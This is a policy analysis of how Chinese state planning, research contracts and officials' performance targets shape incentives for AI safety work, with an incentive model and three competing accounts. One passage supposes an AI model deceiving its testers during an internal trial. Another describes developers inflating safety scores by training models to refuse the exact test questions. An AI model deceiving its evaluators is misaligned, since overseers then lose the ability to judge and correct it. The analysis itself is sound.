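# How Chinese State-Directed Science Programs Shape Incentives for AI Safety

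## How China plans, funds and grades research

China's government sets science and technology goals in national plans, turns many of them into numerical targets, and judges officials, universities and companies by whether they meet them. People disagree about how this affects AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Rewards for growth and technical results may push safety work aside, or the same system of plans and targets may improve safety once leaders ask for it. State programs may also matter little, because private companies and markets drive frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

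### Plans, megaprojects and the Commission at the top

The best-known instrument is the five-year plan. The Communist Party's Central Committee issues recommendations, the government drafts an outline from them, and the national legislature adopts it. The fifteenth plan, adopted in March 2026, runs to 2030. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society said in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on the new plan, that five-year plans long ago became high-level guidance. Ministries and local governments supply many of the numbers.

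China also makes longer plans for science. The one for 2006–2020 created 16 "megaprojects", each a large organization working on a chosen technology under central direction. *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung et al., 2023) lists a second set of 16 that runs to 2030. The government still uses megaprojects. In July 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) invited bids for one on smart manufacturing and robots (*智能制造系统和机器人国家科技重大专项2025年度项目（第二批）申报指南*, 2025). Beijing has kept the long plan for 2021–2035 secret. It also withheld the 2021–2025 plan for science and technology, as the Hoover Institution's *China Refocuses Its Science and Technology Ecosystem on Innovation and Security* (2025) points out. Outsiders have to infer what the plans contain from calls for proposals and provincial documents.

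The model for this kind of science is the nuclear weapons program. In 1962, after the split with the Soviet Union, the Party set up a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai that coordinated 26 ministries and some 900 other bodies. Between 1964 and 1970 China tested an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb and a satellite. Chinese officials call the method the "whole-of-nation system", in which leaders choose an objective and assign people, money and institutions to it. Naughton and colleagues count two revivals, one after the foreign sanctions of 1989 and one after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. They treat the Central Science and Technology Commission, created in March 2023, as the fourth round. Their reading fits the State Council's account of the reform, in which State Councilor Xiao Jie told legislators that China faced "external containment and suppression".

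The Commission is a Party body that replaced several coordinating groups under the State Council, China's cabinet. According to the *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research center), the Commission decides on strategic tasks and major research projects and coordinates the national laboratories. The Ministry of Science and Technology serves as its executive arm, and provincial Party committees set up counterparts to the Commission. The national science ethics committee moved under the Commission too, so the leaders who set research goals now also direct the experts who advise on research ethics.

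Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Party's top committee, chairs the Commission. It has no public website, and the Hoover Institution could find only three officially named members. Its control over research funding is easier to see. MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024) reported that the Commission, acting through the science ministry, had compelled MIIT, the environment ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering to adopt rules stressing its oversight of the research they fund. Article 1 of the Academy's *国家重点研发计划“工程科学与综合交叉”重点专项管理实施细则（暂行）* (2024) supports this account, giving the rules' purpose as carrying out the Commission's decisions.

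### One goal, from national plan to final review

In 2017 the State Council declared that China should lead the world in AI by 2030. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) calls this goal aspirational but backed by steady commitment. The Council also set targets for the "core AI industry" of more than 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 400 billion by 2025, as Shine's *China eyes AI leadership globally* reported at the time. MIIT's action plan for 2018–2020 then turned the ambition into goals for particular products and technologies (available in English as DigiChina's *Translation*).

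A goal like this reaches laboratories through a contract. One of the main channels is the National Key R&D Program, and the Ministry of Science and Technology and Ministry of Finance's *国家重点研发计划管理暂行办法* (2024) sets out its rules. Ministries, local governments, research bodies and companies propose topics. The science ministry compares them, names a lead agency for each (often another ministry) and sends the list up for approval. The lead agency writes an implementation plan containing lists of problems and goals, the "landmark results" it expects and how it will test for them. The science and finance ministries vet the plan, and a national advisory commission comments on it.

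Each year the lead agency turns part of that plan into a call for proposals. Every project in the call must have specific indicators that a reviewer can check. A professional management agency then runs the competition, the lead agency approves the winners, and the winners sign a task contract that fixes their goals, division of labor and schedule. Under the program's funding rules, *国家重点研发计划资金管理办法* (2025), projects can draw on local governments, their own institutions and private finance as well as central money.

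MIIT's December 2025 call for applications covered seven programs, including intelligent robots and advanced computing. Under the ministry's *工业和信息化部关于发布国家重点研发计划“工业软件”等7个重点专项2025年度项目申报指南的通知* (2025), applicants had at least 50 days to apply. They needed a recommendation from a provincial department, central ministry or industry body, which was responsible for the truth of what they submitted. Some projects were open challenges, in which the government publishes a problem and invites anyone qualified to solve it. The winners sign a "military order", a pledge to deliver, and face checks at set milestones. In return, the ministry drops its usual requirements for the team leader's age, degree and rank.

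The *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南*, a separate call for work on open challenges in AI, has the clearest examples of these indicators. It lists 54 tasks, nearly all with numerical goals for 2027. For instance, a chip for training large models should work with more than 90 percent of such models and reach at least 90 percent of the computing performance of leading foreign training chips at a common numerical precision.

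Within six months of a Key R&D project's end, the management agency reviews it against its contract, and the lead agency passes or fails it. Reviewers look first at whether the team met its goals and indicators. They also consider the benefits of the results, staff training, management and spending, according to the MIIT Industry Development Promotion Center's *工业和信息化部产业发展促进中心国家重点研发计划重点专项项目综合绩效评价工作细则* (2024). The science and finance ministries then grade the lead agency by evaluating the whole program. The result influences later decisions about whether to continue the program and which agencies should run new ones. Researchers and the ministry officials above them therefore both have an incentive to see the indicators met.

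Later checks are weaker. The science ministry is supposed to check within three years whether anyone uses the results, but in 2024 Li, Zhang and colleagues were still drawing lessons from a pilot of such checks (*国家重点研发计划项目成果后评估试点实践研究*).

The contract affects incentives for safety research because it defines what counts as success before the work starts. The rules mention ethics and safety, but mostly as matters of conduct. MIIT's call, for example, requires leaders of sensitive projects to study and obey the relevant rules, which a team building a better chip or robot can do without discovering anything about safety. Safety can also be a research goal if the people drafting the call include it. One task in the AI call is to build a tool for hardening open-source models. The tool must cut the success rate of previously unknown attacks by more than 80 percent while reducing the model's professional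 performance by no more than 3 percent.

### From Beijing to an official's career

The same national goal also passes down through local government. *Local Governance in China* explains that each level turns the directives it receives into targets for the level below. Localities also do most of the spending, so a goal makes little progress if local officials ignore it. In 2024, localities accounted for about 86 percent of China's general public expenditure, according to finance ministry figures reported in Liu's *增长5.7%!科学技术支出11505亿元*.

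In May 2018, the Economic and Information Technology Commission of Jiangsu, a rich coastal province, sent its *江苏省新一代人工智能产业发展实施意见* to its counterparts in every city, stating that the document carried out both the State Council's AI plan and MIIT's. Guangdong aimed to grow its core AI industry from about 26 billion yuan to more than 150 billion by 2025, Asia Times reported. At city level, Guangzhou offers a million yuan each to companies that reached the last round of the National Key R&D Program but lost out for reasons such as a lack of central funds. Under the city government's *2025年度国家重点研发计划“递补支持”专题（高新技术方向）重大科技项目申报指南*, Guangzhou pays 60 percent when the company signs the contract and the rest when it passes a milestone.

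The target responsibility system links these documents to officials' careers, because superiors assign officials numerical goals and grade them on the results. Specialists usually sort the goals by the consequences of missing them. Hard targets are binding and measurable, while soft targets are neither and carry less weight in evaluations, so officials give them lower priority. Missing a veto target cancels an official's good results on everything else. Economic growth has been the most important hard target and in many places a veto target as well, according to The Diplomat's *Changing Cadre Incentives* (2024).

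Zhao (2016), writing for a State Council research center, described township governments, at the bottom of the hierarchy, whose superiors scored them on tax revenue, investment, social stability, Party organization and even newspaper subscriptions. Many inspectors arrived at the end of each season and each year. Twenty of the townships applied a veto to family planning, the enforcement of birth limits. The IMF's *Performance Management in China* (2011) explained that the agency responsible for a policy at one level checks compliance at the level below, and that cities publish league tables of the units under them.

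An AI target can affect a mayor's evaluation through its effect on growth, tax revenue and investment, which mayors are scored on, even if the target itself is never listed.

Analysts disagree about how well the hard–soft–veto scheme describes the present. Wang (2018), in *Reassessing the Performance Evaluation System in the Xi Jinping Era*, argued that it no longer captures the content of evaluations or the behavior of officials under Xi. De Facto's *China's Governance Shift* describes officials who now see less reward in exceeding numerical targets and more danger in making a political mistake. But numerical targets still matter. In the 2026 DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote that local governments had recently raced to build data centers to hit regional and national indicators, often with little regard for the electricity grid or for demand. *Pressure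 on officials will hinder policy in China* (2018) counted four separate instruments for evaluating local officials and predicted that officials would grow indifferent to whatever lay outside their targets.

### Why the numbers grow on the way down

Lower levels of government often promise more than the central government asks for. Researchers at Nesta, a British innovation foundation, added up the targets in local AI plans that gave figures. The total was a core AI industry worth 429 billion yuan by 2020, nearly three times the national goal of 150 billion. According to another Nesta essay, Sichuan's target was double Beijing's, although Beijing had more than 20 times as many AI firms.

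The Chinese phrase for this is *cengceng jiama*, "adding weight at every layer." The usual explanation is that an official who must deliver 100 has reason to ask subordinates for 120, since some will fall short. Officials of the same rank also compete for a small number of promotions, and a modest goal looks bad beside a neighbor's ambitious one. The AI figures are consistent with this explanation but are far from proving it. Some cities, including Hangzhou and Hefei, had AI policies before the national plan existed, so they can't have been adding to an order from above.

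The definitions are also inconsistent. China Daily put Shanghai's AI sector at over 70 billion yuan at the end of 2018, while Xinhua put the whole country's core AI industry at 68.6 billion yuan for that year. Both figures can be correct only if they count different things, and a city that can choose what to count can meet an ambitious target more easily. Some of the 429 billion yuan is probably existing business relabelled to fit a rewarded category.

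### The record so far

The system has nonetheless produced results. China's total spending on research and development rose by 224 percent between 2012 and 2023, against 120 percent in the United States, and ten of the fifteen universities with the most papers in the top tenth of their fields are Chinese. The Hoover Institution, which is critical of the Chinese government, reports both figures and says the results warrant respect. It also says China leads the world in some of the industries named in its Made in China 2025 plan, and attributes this lead partly to leadership and investment and partly to subsidies, forced technology transfer and theft. However, Chinese universities have been rewarded for publishing, so their high paper counts partly reflect those rewards.

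Chinese officials know about these weaknesses. Universities transfer fewer than 5 percent of their patents to users, compared with 54 percent in the United States. Ben Murphy of CSET argued in the DigiChina forum that too many discoveries happen in state universities and institutes with weak links to the companies that could use them, and he read the new five-year plan as a tacit admission that the problem is getting worse. According to a Chinese commentary quoted by Naughton and colleagues, some researchers have applied to several ministries for money for the same project under different names. Misconduct and outright fraud are also problems.

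The government pledged to raise basic research to 8 percent of research spending by 2025, but in 2022 the share fell from 6.5 to 6.3 percent. Naughton and colleagues think the mission-driven system tends to draw resources away from basic research. Nobody can specify in advance what basic research will find, whereas a foreign chip that China wants to match already exists and has published specifications. Naughton and colleagues also credit policymakers with seeing the problem, since basic research did get a growing share of the government's science budget.

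### Who matters for AI

The grading rules for projects are public, but how the ministries and the regulator are graded has to be inferred mostly from their duties. The last column below is therefore more certain for laboratories and companies under contract than for anyone else.

| Body | Part in AI | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Works as the Commission's executive arm; plans and audits research programs | Programs that follow Party priorities and pass final review |
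| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Leads programs in robotics, computing and industrial software; promotes AI in factories | Landmark products and their adoption by industry |
| National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry | Drafts the five-year plans; steers large investments | Growth and delivery of the plan |
| Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator | Runs model filing, the registration and security assessment that a public generative AI service must pass | Services and content that stay within the rules |
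| State laboratories, such as Pengcheng Lab | Do research and supply computing power, often with companies | Indicators in their task contracts |
| Private developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek | Build most of the leading models | Customers and investors; contract indicators where they take state projects; model filing |

According to Naughton and colleagues, research institutes in the consortia that the government now organizes around key technologies commit to meeting specific technical targets and putting the results to use, and academic publications now count for less. This could help or hurt safety research, depending on whether any of the targets concern safety.

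Companies are the hardest to place in this system. Hannas and colleagues called state involvement in Chinese AI "ubiquitous", and one of their examples was a language model with 260 billion parameters that the search company Baidu launched with Pengcheng Lab in 2021. Yang Hongshan of Renmin University, whom Naughton's group quotes, thought that market players were already very active in AI applications and that the whole-of-nation system was largely unnecessary there. These views are compatible, because the state can be involved everywhere without setting the goals of a company's main model. The fifteenth five-year plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical routes and partners on state-funded projects. A target in a task contract binds a private developer only for the work under that contract, whereas model filing applies to any developer that offers a generative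 AI service to the public.

### What "safety" means in Chinese

In English, "AI safety" usually covers accidents, misuse and loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. "Security" means protection against attackers. Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) for both. The word also covers political security, the protection of Party rule, so a chatbot that produces forbidden political content is an *anquan* problem as much as one that helps somebody build a weapon.

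Official documents use *anquan* in a wide range of senses. In the 2025 AI call, it describes defenses against attacks on models, protection against data leaks, and a system to prevent accidents with dangerous chemicals in laboratories. In MIIT's call for the Key R&D Program, the examples are biosecurity and information security. The Guangdong Department of Industry and Information Technology's *广东省工业和信息化厅关于开展2026年省级制造业当家重点任务保障专项资金支持推动人工智能赋能新型工业化标杆项目入库的预通知* (2025), which invites companies to apply for AI subsidies, excludes any that had a major *anquan* accident in the previous three years. The word appears there in a list, between quality and environmental protection, and means ordinary workplace safety.

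Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" each time they translate *anquan*. In her contribution to the DigiChina forum, Mei Danowski wrote of "secure and reliable" products and, a few paragraphs later, of "safe and reliable" ones, apparently for the same Chinese phrase. She added that the purpose of such products was to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, which is neither safety nor security in the sense most English-speaking AI researchers have in mind. *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) lists the "AI Safety Governance Framework" among the main policy documents, but it could just as correctly be called a security framework. Readers can therefore learn little about work on loss of control from the number of *anquan* projects, or the money spent on them, without checking what the projects are for.

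## What incentive theory predicts

When an employer can measure only part of a job, rewarding that part draws effort away from the parts that are hard to measure. Economists call this the multitask problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduced the standard model of it with a dispute about teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Supporters thought such pay would make teachers work harder. Critics thought teachers would neglect creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the exam. They showed that the critics could be right even if the exam measures basic skills perfectly and teachers respond strongly to money.

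A laboratory under a Chinese research contract may face the same problem. A reviewer can measure a chip's speed against the goal in the contract, but would find it much harder to check whether a model would accept correction from its developers.

### A developer with two jobs

A simplified version of the model has an AI developer choosing how much effort to put into capability (a) and into safety (s). The developer tries to make this sum as large as possible:

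b·a + v·s − ½(a² + s²) − γ·a·s

Here b is the reward for measured capability, such as a subsidy, a passed review or sales, and v is the value the developer gets from safety, whether from regulators, customers or the staff's own convictions. The squared terms make each extra unit of effort harder to supply than the last. Gamma (γ), which lies between −1 and 1, measures how much the two kinds of work compete for the same engineers and computers. A positive γ means doing more of one makes the other harder.

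The developer stops adding effort when a little more would cost as much as it brings in. For capability, that happens when b = a + γs, and for safety when v = s + γa. Solving the two equations together gives:

s = (v − γb)/(1 − γ²)

a = (b − γv)/(1 − γ²)

If γ is positive, a higher b lowers s. The developer does less safety work although nobody has cut the reward for it. With γ at 0.5, the results are:

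| Reward for capability (b) | Value of safety (v) | Capability effort (a) | Safety effort (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The units are arbitrary, so only the directions of the effects matter. Doubling the reward for capability eliminates most of the safety effort, and raising that reward to 1.2 eliminates all of it. Raising the value of safety to 1.0 restores safety effort but reduces capability effort from 0.93 to 0.67. A government that wants both safety and capability therefore has to accept slower progress on capability, at least while γ is positive.

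It could also go back to the first row by halving the reward for capability. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. If nobody can measure the task, only the second method works. In the extreme case, where the two tasks are perfect substitutes for the worker and one can't be measured, the employer does best by paying no bonus at all. A government that manages by targets would find this advice hard to follow.

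Two of their other remedies are closer to what China does. One is to give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, much as China has one ministry promoting AI in industry and a separate regulator registering AI services. This has limits because an outside agency can test a model, but the developer has to train it. The other is to restrict what people may do when their performance is hard to judge, as China does by requiring a security assessment before a public launch.

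### Paying for a safety score

The last row of the table assumes that somebody can reward safety itself. In practice, a regulator rewards something it can observe, such as a test score, and a developer can raise a score without making the model safer. For example, it might train the model to refuse the exact questions on the test.

Suppose the regulator demands a score of 0.67. Each point can come from real safety work or from faking, and a faked point costs the developer c. A unit of real work now saves the cost of faking one, so it is worth v + c to the developer, and safety effort becomes:

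s = (v + c − γb)/(1 − γ²)

With b = 1 and v = 0.6 again, the regulator sees a score of 0.67 whatever faking costs. If faking is free, real safety effort stays at 0.13 and the developer fakes the rest. Real effort rises to 0.27 if a faked point costs 0.1, and reaches 0.67 only if a faked point costs at least 0.4.

The penalty for failing the test does not appear in the formula. Once the penalty is big enough to make the developer want to pass, increasing it achieves nothing. Making the test harder to fake does help, such as by keeping the questions secret or letting outsiders choose them. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her geography students the answers to a statewide test, to improve her own rating.

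This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Majka and El-Mhamdi give the familiar version in *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail when it is used as a target, only some of which involve cheating. Every score contains some noise, so the model at the top of a safety ranking is probably both safer and luckier than average. The relationship between a score and what it measures can also break down at extremes. A model that refuses more dangerous requests is usually safer, but one that refuses everything may just be useless. Sometimes the people in charge change the number without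 changing what it measures, as when a school inflates its own grades. And sometimes the people they are trying to influence find an easier route to the reward. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India began breeding cobras because the British paid for dead ones.

Chinese AI policy may be an example of the last kind. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's study of more than 6,000 model filings, found that dozens of cities pay companies 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing. Many local governments cite the number of models as a sign of innovation. Qian suspects that companies submit some filings only for the subsidies. Studies of patents and research spending test for this behavior more directly.

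### Promotion tournaments and bad news

For officials, much of b comes from the hope of promotion. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, found that top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 were more likely to rise and less likely to lose their posts when their provinces did better economically. Economists call such competition a tournament because promotion depends on how officials perform relative to one another.

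Cao, Julio and colleagues (2015), in *Political Turnover, Ownership, and Corporate Investment*, argue that the system gives new governors reason to influence where capital goes, particularly early in their terms. Investment shows up quickly in the figures, whereas the benefit of safety work is the absence of an accident, perhaps years after the governor has moved on.

Li and Zhou's data, however, end in 1995 and do not cover AI. Later researchers disagree about how much economic performance matters for promotion compared with political connections. A promotion tournament could even reward safety if superiors could credibly rank officials on it.

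Officials also have reason to keep bad news from their superiors. Suppose an official learns of an accident. Reporting it brings a penalty R. Hiding it brings no penalty unless someone finds out, which happens with probability p. The official then receives R plus an extra penalty C for the concealment. Reporting is the better choice only if R is less than p(R + C), so C must be greater than R(1 − p)/p. If the chance of discovery is one in four, C must be more than three times R.

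A veto target on accidents makes R very large. Such a target may produce clean records without making laboratories safer, unless the government punishes concealment much more severely or gets better at detecting it. Near misses are the easiest to hide. An explosion has witnesses, but perhaps only a few engineers will ever know that a model deceived its testers during an internal trial.

Zhang (2024) argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that China's regulatory hierarchy has a "chronic information deficit." In a University of Cologne summary, *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*, she warns that by the time top policymakers notice the harm from AI, it could be too late to reverse it. Her precedents include Covid-19 and the 2021 energy crisis. These show that the state can respond late, but they aren't evidence about AI laboratories, where researchers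 also publish papers and change jobs.

### Where the assumptions may fail

Crowding out depends on γ being positive, and Chinese leaders say it isn't. Ding Xuexiang, the science commission's chair, denied at Davos in January 2025 that development and safety contradict each other, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #19*. He said a driver who can't rely on the brakes can't accelerate with confidence. If he is right and γ is −0.5, raising b from 0.5 to 1 increases safety effort from 1.13 to 1.47. Growth targets would then promote safety by themselves, and leaders would have less need to demand it.

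Some safety work makes products better. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) imagines a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and thinks countries should want even their adversaries to adopt it. He also says China's registration and testing of models did not dramatically slow innovation, which suggests that γ is small for that kind of *anquan*. But the early rules he describes were mostly about controlling information. Testing whether a model might escape human control uses staff and computing power and gives customers little they can see, so γ is probably higher there. The industry ministry evidently expected some conflict between safety and performance too, since its call for a model-hardening tool allowed a small loss of performance.

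The model also treats resources as scarce, but a subsidy that lets a laboratory hire more people could increase both kinds of work. Developers' beliefs also affect v. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, says that Chinese laboratories see American ones as dealing with the hard problems of alignment and think they can piggyback on the results. A company that expects to copy safety methods later has less reason to develop its own now, whatever its government's targets are.

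The equations would describe a company in California just as well if b stood for revenue or benchmark rank, because nothing in them is specific to China or to governments. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, writes that American developers cite China as the reason they must race, although their strongest pressure seems to come from one another. Companies can also choose how their safety is measured, and Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center in Beijing, describes firms picking safety benchmarks that favor their own approaches. Weak safety work at a Chinese developer is therefore poor evidence that state targets harm safety, unless developers without such targets do better.

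### Three accounts of the Chinese case

The **crowding-out account** holds that state targets for growth and capability push safety aside. Zhang is its most careful proponent. She argues that the Chinese state lacks a strong commitment to strict regulation because it is also policymaker, investor, supplier and customer in AI. In her view, China's AI laws send a "strong pro-growth signal", competition leads firms to give safety lower priority, and the mandatory assessments concentrate on information control. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then both at the Center for a New American Security, go further. Their 2023 Foreign Affairs article, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, opens with the Chernobyl disaster, and in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said that Beijing takes more care to hide accidents than to avoid them. Their case rests largely on China's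 record in other fields, such as the silencing of doctors who warned about Covid.

The **mandate account** holds that the same system can deliver safety once leaders make it a priority, which in the model means raising v. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety organization Concordia AI, argues in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (2025) that Chinese leaders have begun to do this and see safety as a prerequisite rather than a constraint. He cites a Politburo study session at which Xi Jinping warned of "unprecedented" risks, the inclusion of AI safety in the national emergency plan, and the removal of more than 3,500 non-compliant products from the market. Those removals could be about content or consumer protection as easily as loss of control.

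Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, add that the leadership has not made artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) a national target. They think Beijing is taking meaningful steps on safety and wants to cooperate. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements to similar effect, but officials can make such statements without acting on them. A better test, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested after China set up an AI safety association, is whether top leaders engage seriously with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments follow.

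In the **company-led account**, private firms and markets drive frontier AI in China. Qian finds that private companies dominate the filings, while state-owned firms and laboratories play a secondary role. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin 2026) describes price wars among about 5,100 AI firms; in May 2024 ByteDance cut one model's price by 99 percent. Companies may also pursue the frontier without Beijing asking them to. In September 2026 The Wire China reported that two new Chinese models had shocked people who thought the country's laboratories weren't focused on the frontier.

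Qian and Lin both give the state a role. Qian calls the system a hybrid because local subsidies shape where companies go and what they register, and Lin gives state direction and market forces equal weight. Lin also reports that DeepSeek, which began without state money, was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by a state-backed fund. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* also gives government support a substantial role in the success of China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The claim that state programs matter little therefore goes further than the evidence its best-known proponents offer.

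The three accounts lead to different expectations:

| If this happens | Crowding-out account | Mandate account | Company-led account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for growth or capability rise | Safety work shrinks | Safety work holds up if leaders insist on it | Little changes unless the market does |
| Leaders call for more safety | Documents multiply, but money and staff stay with capability | Budgets, staff and binding rules follow | Firms do what registration requires and little more |
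| Officials set a numerical safety target | Scores improve more than safety | Both improve | Firms treat it as a cost of entering the market |
| Researchers compare state-funded and private work | State projects with capability targets neglect safety most | State laboratories take the lead on safety | Customers and competitors explain most differences |
| A serious accident occurs | Superiors learn of it late, often from outsiders | Official reporting catches it early | Disclosure depends on the firm's commercial interests |

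Different accounts can be right at different times. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the balance between control and growth shifts in cycles as China's view of its own technological and economic position changes. Zhang similarly links lenient regulation to the economic slump that began in early 2023. If they are right, b and v both change over the cycle, so evidence from a slump may support the crowding-out account, while evidence from a more confident period may support the mandate account.

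## What China's AI plans say about growth and safety

China's main AI plans set numerical goals for growth and adoption, but none for AI safety. This fits the crowding-out account, because officials tend to neglect work that no target covers. Recent plans also devote far more space to safety than earlier ones did, as the mandate account would predict. Plans are good evidence of what leaders want officials to attend to. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China, 2026) ranks five-year plans among the country's most authoritative policy documents, with influence over budgets, regulatory agendas and officials' incentives.

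### Five texts compared

The table covers the State Council's 2017 AI development plan, the last two five-year plans, Xi Jinping's April 2025 remarks to the Politburo, and the State Council's detailed August 2025 guidelines for "AI+", a campaign announced in 2024 to spread AI through the economy.

| Text | Numerical goals | Safety provisions | Number, deadline or responsible body for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
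| AI development plan (2017) | Core AI industry above 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030 | First AI laws and ethical norms; capacity to assess and control AI safety | Deadline of 2025 |
| 14th Five-Year Plan (2021) | Research spending up more than 7% a year; core digital industries at 10% of GDP by 2025 | Faster innovation in AI safety technology | None |
| Xi's Politburo remarks (April 2025) | None | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | None |
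| AI+ guidelines (August 2025) | Adoption of AI agents and new smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | None |
| 15th Five-Year Plan (March 2026) | Research spending up more than 7% a year; core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP by 2030 | Risk management over AI's whole lifecycle; monitoring, early warning and emergency response; stronger registration and security assessment | None |

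China arguably met the one safety deadline, since by 2025 the internet regulator had issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. The deadline probably did little to prompt these rules. Singer and Sheehan describe the first years after the 2017 plan as ones of heavy investment and minimal regulation, when the regulator played only a marginal role. They trace the first AI rules to the Party's worry that personalized feeds would displace officially approved news.

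The AI+ percentages are hard to interpret. They refer to the adoption of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and new smart devices. Smart AI Trends (2026), an anonymous blog, describes them as AI "penetration across key sectors", a different quantity. A local official reporting progress could probably choose a convenient measure. Some provinces had set targets before the State Council published its percentages. Liaoning's target, in the industrial northeast, was an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

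Planners are still aiming for a much larger figure. In March 2026 Zheng Shanjie, who heads the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. In 2017 the State Council had set the same figure for 2030, so the ambition has lasted through the pandemic, American controls on chip exports and the shock of ChatGPT.

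None of the fifteenth plan's 20 headline indicators concerns AI safety. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English version from a project on Chinese legal reform, lists them all. The two under "Security and Safeguards" measure the capacity to produce grain and energy. Eight indicators are binding, including air quality, forest cover and years of schooling. The other 12 are "anticipatory", a weaker status for goals that depend largely on markets.

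The three innovation indicators aren't very demanding, which is a reason to doubt that they will crowd out safety. Research spending grew by 9.1 percent in 2025, and the plan's target is only a little over 7 percent a year. Core digital industries had already reached 10.5 percent of GDP in 2024. All three indicators are also anticipatory, so on paper governors are held to them less strictly than to the target for fine dust. That is a weaker reason, because GDP growth is also anticipatory and has long been one of the targets that matter most to officials' careers. Any strong pressure is more likely to come from the targets that ministries and local governments add as they pass the plan down.

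### What is new in the fifteenth plan

The fourteenth five-year plan briefly mentioned AI safety, calling for faster innovation in AI safety technology. The new plan covers the subject in much more detail, across several chapters. The heading of AI Safety in China's analysis calls the new plan the first five-year plan to include AI safety, but the article acknowledges the earlier reference.

Most of the plan's AI safety provisions are in chapter 14. The government promises to improve AI laws and ethical guidelines and to strengthen algorithm registration, transparency management and security assessment. It also promises to manage risk over AI's "full lifecycle", from development through use, instead of only checking a product before launch. Monitoring is meant to detect problems, early warning to alert the authorities, and emergency response to contain the damage.

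This language closely follows Xi's remarks of April 2025. AI Safety in China translates the first part as "safety monitoring" and EUCLERA as "security monitoring", because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either. Early warning and emergency response both depend on people passing on bad news, which officials often have reason to hide. The passage does not assign the work to an agency, require anyone to report incidents or set a date.

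The plan is also vague about what might go wrong. Its only concrete examples of AI risks are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, although it mentions AI's effect on jobs several times. Loss of control is not among the examples. AI Safety in China considers general wording sensible in a document that has to last five years. That is fair, but the plan gives plenty of specifics elsewhere, such as a target of 500,000 new base stations for an advanced form of 5G.

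Two less prominent provisions of the plan could affect safety research. Its AI research priorities include interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs, which may help researchers detect dangerous behavior. The plan also calls for judging applied research mainly by feedback from users and the market. Users can tell whether a model is useful, but they seldom know whether its developer tested it for loss of control.

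Other documents from the same legislative session show ministries responsible for economic growth adopting the language of safety. In its work report, the NDRC called for faster construction of a system to prevent and control AI safety risks. The previous year's report had only briefly mentioned including safety and ethics in AI research. Li Lecheng, the industry minister, told reporters that AI must "remain under the control of people". The premier's annual report mentioned AI governance for the first time. These statements are easy to make, but two of them came from the NDRC and the industry ministry, which are among the bodies with the most reason to put growth first.

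### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials have written much more about loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has published a new version every September since 2024, with guidance from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the Xinhua news agency's website, says the drafters of version 3.0 included companies, research institutes and two bodies specializing in cyberspace and data. Firms that the framework is meant to guide therefore helped write it.

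China's AI Safety Governance Framework is non-binding guidance. DataGuidance's *China*, a legal summary of version 1.0, describes it as neither a mandatory law or regulation nor a national standard. The Carnegie Endowment also called version 2.0 non-binding, but thought it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. In a state television interview carried in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, said regulators could use version 3.0 as a yardstick for companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the annual updates let the regulator keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules.

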